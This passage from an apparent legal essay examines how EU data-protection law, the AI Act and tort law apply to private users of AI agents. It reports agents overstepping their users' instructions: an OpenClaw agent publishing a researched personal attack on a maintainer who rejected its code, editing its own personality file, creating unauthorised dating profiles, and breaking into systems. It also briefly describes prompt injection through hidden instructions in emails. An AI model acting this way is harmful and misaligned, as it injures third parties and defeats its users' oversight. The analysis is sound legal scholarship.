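The fifth case is the diarist's agent, which reads her inbox and diary and emails the people in them. If it only sends her sister an apology, the exemption should apply as it would if she had typed the message herself. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an overview of the law, gives the similar example of a man's email to a friend about his nephew, which normally falls outside the GDPR.

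But the exemption depends on the activity, and she does not know in advance what the agent will do. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that it is hard to specify beforehand which personal data an agent will process or for what purposes. The paper raises this as a problem for assessing privacy risks before deployment, but it also affects an individual who needs to know whether she is exempt. Her agent might email the sister, then send the neighbours quotes from the entries about her colleague's drinking, and then write to the colleague's manager. The email to the sister is ordinary private correspondence, but the one to the manager concerns the colleague's job and looks much less like it, even though her instruction never changed.

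AI agents have already done things their users did not want. Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026) reports that a security company saw agents take a dozen potentially dangerous actions, including deleting an inbox and sharing personal information. The article focuses on OpenClaw, an open-source system for building agents that reportedly has more than three million users.

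Spain's data-protection authority has published a useful rule for such systems. In 71 pages of guidance from February 2026, described in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), it adopts a "rule of 2". Without human oversight, an agent should not combine all three of these features:

- it processes input from sources that the user cannot trust;
- it has access to sensitive data;
- it takes action that affects people without asking first.

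The diarist's agent has all three, because anyone can email her, the diary covers her sister's illness, and the agent sends messages by itself. A stranger could email hidden instructions telling it to forward the diary. She could remove most of that risk by approving each message before it is sent. However, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the Spanish advice on reducing risks is addressed to controllers and processors, so an exempt user has no data-protection duty to follow it.

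The Dutch authority addressed users more directly, warning on 12 February 2026 against OpenClaw and similar open-source agents because of the risk of data breaches, account takeovers and remote access by outsiders. PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a Trojan horse* (2026) adds that the authority says users give OpenClaw full access to their computer, including email, files and online services.

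According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the warning holds the organisation that deploys an agent fully accountable, but the authority's own Dutch text also names individual users. This goes further than the authority's scraping guidelines, in which it told private individuals that the GDPR would not apply to them. The two positions are compatible. A warning cannot make the GDPR apply to someone whom Article 2 exempts, but users can be responsible for securing their own computers without being controllers. They become controllers if they step outside the exemption.

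Dutch State Secretary Aerdts told parliament on 29 April 2026 that one risk of autonomous assistants is that it may no longer be clear who is responsible for what they do (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA)*, 2026). Aerdts also repeated the authority's advice not to use experimental agents such as OpenClaw on systems with confidential or privacy-sensitive data. Under that advice, the diarist should not have connected one to her laptop.

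Ireland's Data Protection Commission has concentrated on the companies. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December, warns that connecting an agent to email or direct messages gives it access to private data "on an unprecedented scale", and notes that the people at the other end of those messages probably do not know about the agent. Several companies had planned to train their models on data extracted from private messages in this way, but committed not to after discussions with the regulator.

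This benefits the sister, whose emails would otherwise have helped train a commercial model without her knowledge. But the Irish statement is about companies training their models. It does not address whether someone who connects an agent to an inbox must tell the other correspondents or get their permission. The agent can still read the sister's emails and act on them. If the diarist's agent uses a local model, there is also no company to make such a commitment. The regulator says it will keep assessing other data-protection issues with agents, so it may yet address some of this.

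### An agent that posts in public

In the last case, the agent publishes what it has written, perhaps as an open letter to the neighbours on a public blog. The exemption does not apply, because the post is open to an indefinite number of people, as Lindqvist's pages were. At least in England, a post in a closed group might still be exempt after the yacht-club ruling in *Phillips v Oloffs*.

It is harder to say whether the diarist is the controller of a post that she did not ask for. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, shows that an AI agent can publish things its user did not ask for. OpenClaw created dating profiles and talked to people on its users' behalf, sometimes without the users' knowledge. At least one fake profile used a real person's photographs without permission.

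A user whose AI agent created a dating profile without her knowledge hardly decided why or how to create it. But she chose the agent, gave it access to her accounts and set its goal. A court would probably find this enough to make her the controller, because the software has no legal personality and the person in the photographs would otherwise have no controller to complain to. That finding would be harder to justify if she had expressly told the agent not to post anything. Whether she would owe compensation is a separate question of liability.

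| Use of AI | Is the user exempt? | Main reason | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model sorts the user's email | Almost certainly | Correspondence that only the user sees | Work email in the same inbox |
| Cloud model sorts the same email | Probably, but the company is not | Online activity can be private | Whether the company must answer requests from the senders |
| Model profiles a neighbour or date from public pages | Probably, for an occasional check | The user keeps the results private | Continuous monitoring resembles Ryneš's camera |
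| Model imitates a former partner | Probably | Nobody else sees or hears it | The relationship is over and the intrusion is serious |
| Agent reads an inbox and writes to people | Probably, for private messages to people the user knows | Correspondence | The agent may go beyond what the user intended |
| Agent posts publicly | No | Anyone can see the post | Whether the user controls a post she did not request |

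### Intrusion without publication

The CJEU's tests concern who can see the data, where the data come from and what activity they serve, but not what the holder can work out from them. This omission mattered less when a private person needed days to learn anything important from scattered public information.

Suppose the neighbour's running club reports that she has dropped out of a spring race, and she has also asked online about safe hair dyes and reviewed a shop that sells prams. A model that reads all three pages may conclude that she is pregnant, although she has told nobody. The EDPB recognises in Opinion 28/2024 that personal data extracted from a model may be inaccurate because the model inferred them statistically. By the same reasoning, the conclusion about the neighbour is personal data even if it is wrong and the pram was a present. But if the diarist keeps it to herself, the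 file is exempt under the audience test, just as a shopping list would be.

Someone who names a neighbour on a public web page as the winner of a baking competition is subject to the GDPR, but someone who keeps a secret file about her suspected pregnancy probably is not. A private detective who compiled the same file for a client would be a controller, with duties towards the neighbour, because the work is professional. People who wanted a thorough investigation of a neighbour used to need someone like a detective. An AI model run at home can now do part of that job without involving anyone who has those duties.

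One objection is that people have always drawn conclusions about their neighbours, and that a law against doing so would come close to regulating thought. The harm, on this view, begins only when somebody acts on those conclusions, and other laws deal with threats and harassment. This is a strong argument for leaving diaries alone, but it is weaker for a file compiled by software, which is searchable, may be stolen, and can contain mistakes that its subject never has a chance to correct. If the file includes a false inference that the colleague lost his driving licence through drink, the diarist may stop inviting him to things, which isn't harassment, and the colleague will probably never learn why.

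Latvia's law on home cameras comes closest to addressing the problem. An owner who uses "technical aids" to structure the information loses the exemption, even without publishing anything. A similar rule for AI would remove the exemption for the profile of the neighbour and, read literally, for the sorted inbox too, since both involve software that organises information about other people. The Working Party's question about potential harm would separate the two cases better, but the diarist would have to answer it herself, without the knowledge of the people concerned.

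## What does the EU AI Act require of private users?

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires almost nothing of people who only use AI privately. Like product-safety law, the Act, in force since August 2024, places most duties on the companies that make AI and the organisations that use it. But a private person can take on duties by building or releasing AI. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned certain systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

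The Act distinguishes AI systems, such as chatbots and image apps, from the general-purpose models inside them. A provider develops a system or model and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer, such as a bank that screens loan applications with AI, uses a system under its authority.

### Two exclusions for the same person

Article 3(4) of the Act excludes anyone who uses a system in a "personal non-professional activity" from its definition of a deployer. Article 2(10) also exempts natural persons engaged in a "purely personal non-professional activity" from the obligations of deployers. Both provisions appear in the law firm Osborne Clarke's updated text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

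The two provisions are hard to reconcile, because someone who is not a deployer has no deployer's obligations for Article 2(10) to remove. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, also wonder how a regulation can apply, or not apply, to obligations. The difference in wording could matter in court, because only Article 2(10) contains the word "purely". Someone whose use is personal but has some wider aim might not qualify for the exemption in Article 2(10), yet still fall outside the definition of a deployer. On a literal reading, that person would have no duties, and "purely" would have no effect.

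| | GDPR household exemption | AI Act exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Purely personal or household activity" | "Purely personal non-professional activity" (Article 2(10)); no "purely" in Article 3(4) |
| What the user escapes | Every GDPR duty for that activity | A deployer's duties only |
| Posting to the open internet | Ends the exemption | Does not end the exclusion, in the European Commission's view |
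| Money | Any real connection with work can end the exemption | Regular economic benefit ends the exclusion |

A private user can be exempt from the AI Act's duties and still be subject to the GDPR. Suppose a householder adds software to his doorbell camera to guess passers-by's moods from their faces. After the Ryneš ruling on home cameras, filming the street probably makes him a controller under the GDPR. A shop using the same software would also have to tell people about it under Article 50(3) of the AI Act, but the householder would not.

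### Volunteers, campaigners and hobbyists

The main guidance on these exclusions is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published in July 2026. The Commission counts an activity as professional if it brings a person regular economic benefit or is part of a business, trade, occupation or freelance work. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can settle what the Act means.

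A hobbyist who posts AI videos for fun has no duties as a deployer, no matter how many people watch. Those duties apply if the videos start to earn regular advertising income, though a single payment would probably not be enough.

A volunteer's duties under the Act depend on whose project she is working on. If a charity with paid staff asks her to make a video, the charity is probably the deployer. If she makes it on her own initiative, as Lindqvist made her parish pages, she probably has no duties. A small club run entirely by volunteers is harder to classify. Article 2(10) covers only natural persons, so the club cannot rely on it. Its activities are hardly "personal", but they may not be professional either.

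The European Commission changed its position on campaigners within two months. Its *Draft guidelines for stakeholder consultation* (May 2026) gave the example of someone who makes a deepfake of the town's mayor to criticise local policy and shares it publicly on social media. The draft treated this as more than a purely personal activity, so the campaigner would have had to label the deepfake. It also stated that criminal activity should not count as purely personal, even if nobody profits from it.

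The July guidelines contain neither point. The excluded uses they list include deepfakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and spread on social media, students' homework, and deepfakes of members of one's own household. A campaigner working for a political party is in a different position, because the party is likely to be the deployer.

The final version is easier to apply, since most people know whether they are making money. The draft was closer to how the CJEU has read "purely" in data-protection law. The court has held that preaching to strangers is not purely personal, and trying to win over voters looks very similar. If the court read Article 2(10) in the same way, the campaigner's best argument would be that Article 3(4) does not contain "purely".

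### Who has to label a deepfake?

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles real people, things or events and would falsely appear authentic. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required the provider of the AI system to embed a machine-readable mark in deepfakes, and the deployer to add a label that people can see or hear without special tools. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

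A private user has no duty to label deepfakes. The Commission gives the example of a family Christmas card with deepfakes on it. The AI provider must mark the images, but the sender need not label them. This is sensible for a card sent to relatives, but the same rule covers the deepfake of the mayor, and people who see it on social media may not know it is fake.

The Act does not require anyone else to label a private person's deepfake. The European Commission does not regard a platform that only distributes other people's content as a deployer, but it encourages platforms to preserve existing marks and help viewers detect AI content. A broadcaster that shows the deepfake may have to label it under other rules.

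Someone who downloads an image model and runs it at home with their own software may produce deepfakes with neither a hidden mark nor a label. Article 50 applies to providers of complete AI systems, including open-source ones, but in the Commission's view it does not apply to people who publish only open-source components, such as a model.

The rules for agents help the people around a private user more. The Commission expects providers to design agents that disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for, including when they manage correspondence. If the diarist uses a ready-made agent, its provider should have designed it to tell her sister that a machine is writing on the diarist's behalf. This duty does not cover a message that the diarist has properly reviewed and sent herself. Following the Spanish advice to approve an agent's messages before they are sent would make the agent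 safer, but her sister might then never learn that AI had written them.

### When a private person becomes a provider

Neither exclusion removes a provider's duties. An individual can be a provider, whether or not they charge for what they release.

Placing a system on the market means supplying it for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include giving it away. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* confirms that a direct download can count as supply. A start-up that offers a free image app is clearly a provider, but a student who uploads a weekend project probably isn't. The *Blue Guide* (2022), the Commission's general guide to EU product law, does not normally treat occasional supplies by hobbyists as commercial. Regular releases, paid features or sponsorship would make the student more likely to count as a provider.

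**Modifying and renaming.** Under the transparency guidelines, a company that retrains an existing generative system and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. The Act's definition of a provider suggests the same for an individual who does this commercially. The Act classes systems for certain sensitive tasks, such as screening job applicants, as high-risk. A person can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting their name on an existing one, substantially modifying it, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk. A programmer who adapts a chatbot to rank applicants for a friend's company could therefore become a provider without having trained a model.

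The Act is most awkward for private users who build their own systems. A person can put a system into service by supplying it "for own use", and this part of the definition does not mention commercial activity. The Commission adds in its guidelines on prohibited practices that someone who develops a system and then uses it is both its provider and its deployer. On a literal reading, the diarist might become a provider if she wrote her own software to connect a downloaded model to her email. She would then have to make sure that her agent told her sister it was an AI.

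There is a good argument that people who assemble an AI agent at home for their own use are not providers under the Act. A provider acts under its "own name or trademark", and few people put a name on software that never leaves their laptop. The Commission's examples of own use also involve companies and public authorities. It would be odd to exempt people who use someone else's agent but regulate those who assemble their own. Still, the legislators could have avoided the doubt by extending the exemption in Article 2(10) to private providers.

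**Using an open-source licence.** Article 2(12) takes AI systems released under free and open-source licences out of the Act, with three exceptions:

- high-risk systems;
- systems that fall under the prohibitions in Article 5;
- systems that fall under the transparency rules in Article 50.

The last exception covers most chatbots, image generators and agents, so the open-source exemption mainly helps developers of simpler tools, such as spam filters. Constantino and van der Linden point out that an open licence does not help a person harmed by the system. They also read the Act as exempting open-source general-purpose models from its rules on such models, even those that pose systemic risk. That reading seems mistaken, because Article 2(12) refers only to systems. The European Commission describes a narrower exemption that relieves open-source model providers of some documentation duties.

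**Fine-tuning a general-purpose model.** A person who changes a general-purpose model enough becomes the provider of a new one, with duties concerning documentation and copyright. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission set an indicative threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the person cannot find out or estimate that figure, the Commission substitutes a fixed number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs in training:

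- 10²³ ÷ 3, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, for an ordinary general-purpose model;
- 10²⁵ ÷ 3, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for a model with systemic risk, the category for the most advanced models.

Private users fall far below both thresholds. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. Suppose the man who wanted a copy of his former partner fine-tunes Qwen 3.8 27B once through a million tokens of her messages. He uses 6 × 27 billion × 1 million, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the lower threshold is about 200,000 times as high. A compute threshold is a reasonable way to find companies that build new models, but it does not measure how intrusive a small change can be.

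### The ban on sexual images

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and added two prohibitions to Article 5 that the Commission had not proposed. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, traces them to the negotiating positions of the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, but the prohibitions apply only from 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

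*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, gives the wording of the two prohibitions. The first covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person taking part in sexual acts, unless the person has given free, "specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" consent. The second covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent, although national law may provide a defence, for example for police work. Both prohibitions apply to "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of a system, but further conditions determine whom they bind.

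**The maker** breaks the ban by releasing a system intended for such images. The maker of a general image generator can also break it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The preamble, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering prompts and outputs. Under the preamble, the corrections that are reasonable after misuse depend partly on how the maker distributes the system, including through open-source release. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Euronews (2026).

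A business user breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material deliberately. This includes bypassing a lawful system's safeguards to make it, but not producing such an image by accident. A design studio may keep using a poorly protected image generator for lawful work.

The ban on use does not appear to bind private users, because it applies only where "the deployer uses the system for the purpose" of making the material, and a private user is not a deployer. A man who uses an app to create a nude image of a colleague from a photograph, for himself, therefore does not break the AI Act, though the company that supplied the app may have. He may still be committing a crime under national law.

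The Commission could have used its draft position on criminal activity to argue that such a man is not acting personally, but it left that position out of the July guidelines. It may return to the question. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news report, says a consultation on draft guidelines for the new ban runs until 8 January 2027. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes in its overview of the rules that the earlier guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the new ban.

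The man's position is less secure if he builds the tool himself. If he fine-tunes an image model to undress people and runs it on his own computer, he might be putting a prohibited system into service for his own use. Like the diarist, he could reply that he has not acted as a provider under his own name. The Act also defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider puts in instructions, advertising and technical documents, and a tool built for one person may have none of these.

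On 3 December, the day after the ban began to apply, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the sites had more than four months' notice.

For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in Parliament. These figures include members whose names appeared only in search records or on pages advertising deepfake tools. The researchers found accessible manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women.

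Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models as well as apps. It is unclear whether the ban does, because it applies to AI systems, and a published model without an interface may not be one. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, told Euronews that platforms would restrict certain prompts, as ChatGPT and Grok already do. Nobody can restrict prompts this way once a model is on a user's own computer.

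### Should private users stay outside the Act?

The argument for excluding private users from the Act is largely the same as the one for the household exemption, that enforcing the law in people's homes would invade their privacy. Constantino and van der Linden think this intrusion would probably be out of proportion to the harm it prevented, except for serious crime, and they compare the exclusion to the rule that lets people make private copies of copyrighted works. The exclusion also suits the way the Act works, because one provider can build a mark or a safeguard into a system that millions of people use, while regulating users would require each of them to learn the rules.

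Constantino and van der Linden argue against the exemption because private use affects other people. A guest may not know that a home assistant is recording the conversation, and someone who receives a private message may not know that AI wrote it. They call it a "serious gap" that the Act sets no transparency duty for AI that people use to communicate with others. The Commission has since narrowed this gap by expecting AI agents to disclose that they are AI, but this does not cover messages and posts that users send themselves. Constantino and van der Linden concede that bringing private users into the Act would not solve all these problems.

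Privacy is a strong reason not to inspect what someone makes at home, but a weak reason to exempt the deepfake of the mayor, because an authority could see from the public post whether it had a label. A labelling rule for public posts would still burden satirists and people who share jokes, and anyone who wanted to deceive voters would probably ignore it. It would mainly affect careless people, who may cause much of the confusion. The May draft was a reasonable compromise on political content, but it offered little protection to private people. A deepfake on a public page that showed a neighbour shoplifting might not have counted as a matter of public interest, although the GDPR would probably apply to the post.

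A label does little to help the victim of a sexual deepfake, who suffers even when everyone knows the image is fake. Extending the ban to private users would address that harm more directly, but the national authorities that enforce most of the Act supervise products on the market and are poorly suited to investigating what people make on their home computers. The police are better placed to do that if national law makes the conduct a crime.

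## Who is liable when a privately run agent harms someone?

When a privately run agent harms someone, the most obvious person to sue is whoever runs it. The victim usually has to prove that this person did something wrong, which is hard if the agent acted without instructions and the records are on a private computer. In February 2026, an agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer, and almost every legal claim he might have brought would have been difficult to pursue.

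### The MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free tool for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month. On 10 February, an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change that it said would make one operation 36% faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers.

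According to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026), the agent published a blog post called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" some 30 to 40 minutes later. It had looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and personal projects. In the post, it attributed his decision to "insecurity, plain and simple" and accused him of protecting his "little fiefdom". The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online.

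In the blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh pieced together that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to its blog.

The person running the agent, whom Shambaugh calls the operator, came forward anonymously and described the project as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

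The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, blog frequently and manage its own reminders. Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator replied only, "you should act more professional". The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and has not explained why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

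The operator also published the agent's personality file, a page of plain English that OpenClaw agents read at the start of each session. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, support free speech and not "stand down" when it was right. The agent was also not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, but everything else was "fair game". The agent could edit the file itself, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

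### Who was behind the attack?

Shambaugh gave odds for three explanations.

| Explanation | Odds | Some of his evidence | The operator's likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without instructions or approval | 75% | It researched and wrote long posts faster than a person could | Carelessness, if any |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator could message the agent throughout, and stayed anonymous | Deliberate publication |
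| A person wrote it while posing as an agent, or by prompting a chatbot | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before | Deliberate publication |

Under the first explanation, the operator may have written a combative personality file, or the agent may have made the file more combative by editing it. Shambaugh thinks the truth is somewhere between the two. He argues that the distinction matters little to victims, because personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way.

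The distinction matters in court because claimants in most civil cases have to show that their claim is more likely true than not. Shambaugh puts the chance that a person deliberately published the attack at only 25%, so on his odds a claim that depended on intent would fail. But his odds are informed guesses, and the operator's message logs could change them completely.

### Is the operator the controller of the post?

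The GDPR may not apply to this case, because nobody has publicly established where the operator lives. If the operator lived in the EU, the household exemption would not cover the post, because the blog was open to anyone, as Lindqvist's parish pages were.

The harder issue is whether someone who neither ordered nor read a post decided why and how to process the personal data in it. As with the dating profiles that OpenClaw created without its users' knowledge, a court would probably treat the person who set up the agent as the controller. The case against this operator is stronger because the agent had instructions to blog about its work and answer people by itself, which made it fairly predictable that it would write about the people who reviewed its code.

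The CJEU's ruling on the Jehovah's Witnesses also makes it harder for a person running an agent to defend themselves by saying they had not read its post. The court held the religious community jointly responsible for its preachers' notes even if it had no access to them. The comparison is imperfect because the preachers, unlike an agent, were people who could be controllers themselves.

As a controller, the operator would have to deal with requests to correct or erase the data. Compensation is less certain, because Article 82 of the GDPR lets a controller avoid liability by proving that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. Someone who told an agent not to ask before replying would struggle to prove that. The journalism exemption would probably not help either, because an operator who had never read the post could hardly claim to have been informing the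 public.

### Defamation

Someone suing for defamation must show that the defendant published a damaging statement about them to at least one other person. In England, they must also show serious harm to their reputation. Calling Shambaugh insecure is probably opinion, which the law protects more strongly than false statements of fact. Shambaugh says the agent also made up some details, and a claim based on those would be stronger.

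The operator's best defence is that the agent published the post and they did not. English law protects someone who was not the author, editor or commercial publisher of a statement, but only if they took reasonable care and had no reason to suspect that they were contributing to a defamatory publication. American courts can treat a negligent act that communicates a statement as publication. A private individual who sues there must generally also show that the defendant was at least negligent about whether the statement was true. In both countries, much would depend on how carefully the operator had supervised the agent.

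The six days matter because courts in both countries have sometimes held people responsible for defamatory statements that they knew about, could have removed and left in place. Once the agent had reported the complaints, the operator could have read the post and deleted it. Not having read the post before it was published is a much weaker excuse for leaving it up than for publishing it.

### Negligence

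In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused foreseeable damage. Negligence law mainly covers physical injury and property damage, and courts are often reluctant to compensate lost reputation or distress alone. A negligence claim would therefore suit someone whose files an agent had deleted better than it would suit Shambaugh.

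Courts usually ask whether a person could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack like this one, which helps the operator. But the operator's agent had instructions not to back down, access to a public blog and permission to answer critics, so some kind of public quarrel was foreseeable, even if a researched personal attack was not. Anyone who runs a similar agent now will find it harder to argue that they couldn't have foreseen such an attack.

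In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns companies that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as evidence of inadequate safeguards. Jurors could reason the same way about a private defendant, although they would then be close to imposing liability without fault.

American judges sometimes express reasonable care as a comparison. A person should take a precaution if

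B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. The agent's website had 26 posts from 8 to 12 February, or about five a day. If each was about 1,000 words long, the operator could have read them all in roughly 20 minutes a day and stopped the attack before it went online. Nobody knew P in February 2026, but a burden of 20 minutes is small enough that P would not have had to be very high.

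### What have courts decided about agents?

The closest decided case involves Perplexity, an AI company that sells a browser with an assistant that can buy things from a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a district court granted an injunction in March 2026 because Amazon had not authorised the access, even if its customers had.

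The Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned the injunction on 4 August. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's reasoning that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". On the facts before the court, the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The judges worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. But Eric Goldman, commenting on the same post, notes that clearing the company could leave its users facing claims instead. The court also pointed out that Amazon could still restrict agents through its terms of service.

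This slightly helps a victim who argues that an agent's actions count as its user's. The shoppers had asked for the purchases, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator probably had not asked for the attack. The judges also said they were not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the area of law that includes defamation and negligence.

Hacking law also applies poorly to an agent that breaks into a computer without being told to. After models under test broke into other organisations' systems in July, Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reported a general view that the companies had probably not broken the Act, partly because no human had decided to break in. OpenAI now faces a civil lawsuit over its agents' attacks (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). A ruling may clarify the duties of a company that tests agents, but a court would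 not necessarily expect the same precautions from a hobbyist.

### Animals and vehicles

Strict liability means that a person must pay for certain harm even if they were careful. In England, keepers of dangerous species are strictly liable for the damage their animals do, but a dog's keeper is generally strictly liable only if they knew about the characteristic that made it dangerous. If a court treated MJ Rathbun like a dog, the operator might escape liability for the first attack but not for a second. The operator would be liable from the start if the court treated agents like a dangerous species.

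Under German law, the keeper of a pet is liable for injuries it causes even without fault, while someone who keeps a working animal can escape liability by proving reasonable care. Data-protection law and the AI Act, by contrast, are more lenient with private people than with businesses. The German rule shows that a private purpose need not reduce a person's responsibility for harm to others.

Germany makes the registered keeper of a vehicle strictly liable for injuries and property damage, even when somebody else was driving. Keepers can bear this liability because the law caps it and requires them to insure against it. Number plates make them easy to find. Agents run at home have no comparable system of insurance and registration.

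The rules on animals and vehicles deal mainly with physical harm, so the comparisons work quite well when an agent unlocks a door or controls a heater, but less well when it damages someone's reputation. Making people strictly liable for everything their agents write would go further than those rules and would sometimes restrict speech.

### What the Product Liability Directive covers

The EU already has strict liability for defective products, and a new version is about to cover software expressly. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable if its product is less safe than people are entitled to expect and causes one of these kinds of damage:

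- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property that people use only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for work.

If a company sells an agent and a defect makes it delete somebody's family photographs, the company must pay for the resulting losses, such as the cost of recovering them, even if the company was careful. It cannot avoid this liability to the victim by contract. It also cannot reduce the payment because a third party, such as a private user who supervised the agent badly, contributed to the damage.

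The Directive would do little for Shambaugh, because it does not cover damage to reputation. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) states in its preamble that privacy infringements and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves either, so a customer whose agent sends money to the wrong account would have to rely on other law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses.

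The Directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity. Putting such software on an open repository does not by itself count as commercial. The Directive does apply if the supplier charges for the software, or takes personal data in exchange and uses the data for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. If a company builds a free component into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in that component, but the volunteer who wrote it is not.

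The operator of a private agent is also outside the Directive. The Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who makes a product for their own use, which could describe a person who assembles an agent at home. But a manufacturer is liable only if it placed the product on the market or put it into service as part of a commercial activity. The AI Act has no such limit for people who build systems for their own use, so the Directive is clearer on this point.

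A victim could instead sue the company behind the model. MJ Rathbun used several companies' models, so the victim would first have to find out which model produced the harmful output. The Directive lets courts order the company to disclose evidence, and lets them presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But the victim must still show that this company's product was probably defective, and the records of which model the agent used may be on the operator's machine.

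Five days before the deadline for implementing the directive, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). EU directives generally do not bind private companies until national law implements them, so an Austrian victim may have to wait to rely on the new rules.

### Should the operator be strictly liable?

The main argument for making operators strictly liable is that they choose to run an agent and can switch it off. A rule based on fault can also reward operators for ignoring what their agents do, because the less they read, the harder it is to prove that they meant any harm. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for claims if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to other people. If it cannot, someone harmed by a stranger's agent may have to bear the loss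 because the stranger took reasonable care.

The objection that strict liability puts the blame in the wrong place is a good reason to make the companies that build agents and models share the liability, but not to excuse an operator who let the agent publish without review. The personality file was rude but fairly tame, and contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. OpenClaw's default file invites the agent to rewrite its own personality, and a company's model wrote the post. Companies can fix such problems for many users at once, while a hobbyist may not understand them.

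A second objection is that strict liability would deter harmless uses. Someone whose agent fixes bugs in free software could face a large, uninsured claim over one bad post. Careful people with savings would be the most likely to stop. People who run agents anonymously would have less reason to stop, because victims could not find them.

A presumption of fault would be a better rule for private users. The operator would be liable unless they could show that they had supervised the agent reasonably. This puts the burden of proof on the person most likely to have the logs. German law already applies a similar rule to employers whose staff harm others. MJ Rathbun's operator would probably be held liable, but the diarist from the opening example could probably show reasonable supervision if she read and approved each email before her agent sent it. The rule would leave a few victims of carefully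 supervised agents uncompensated.

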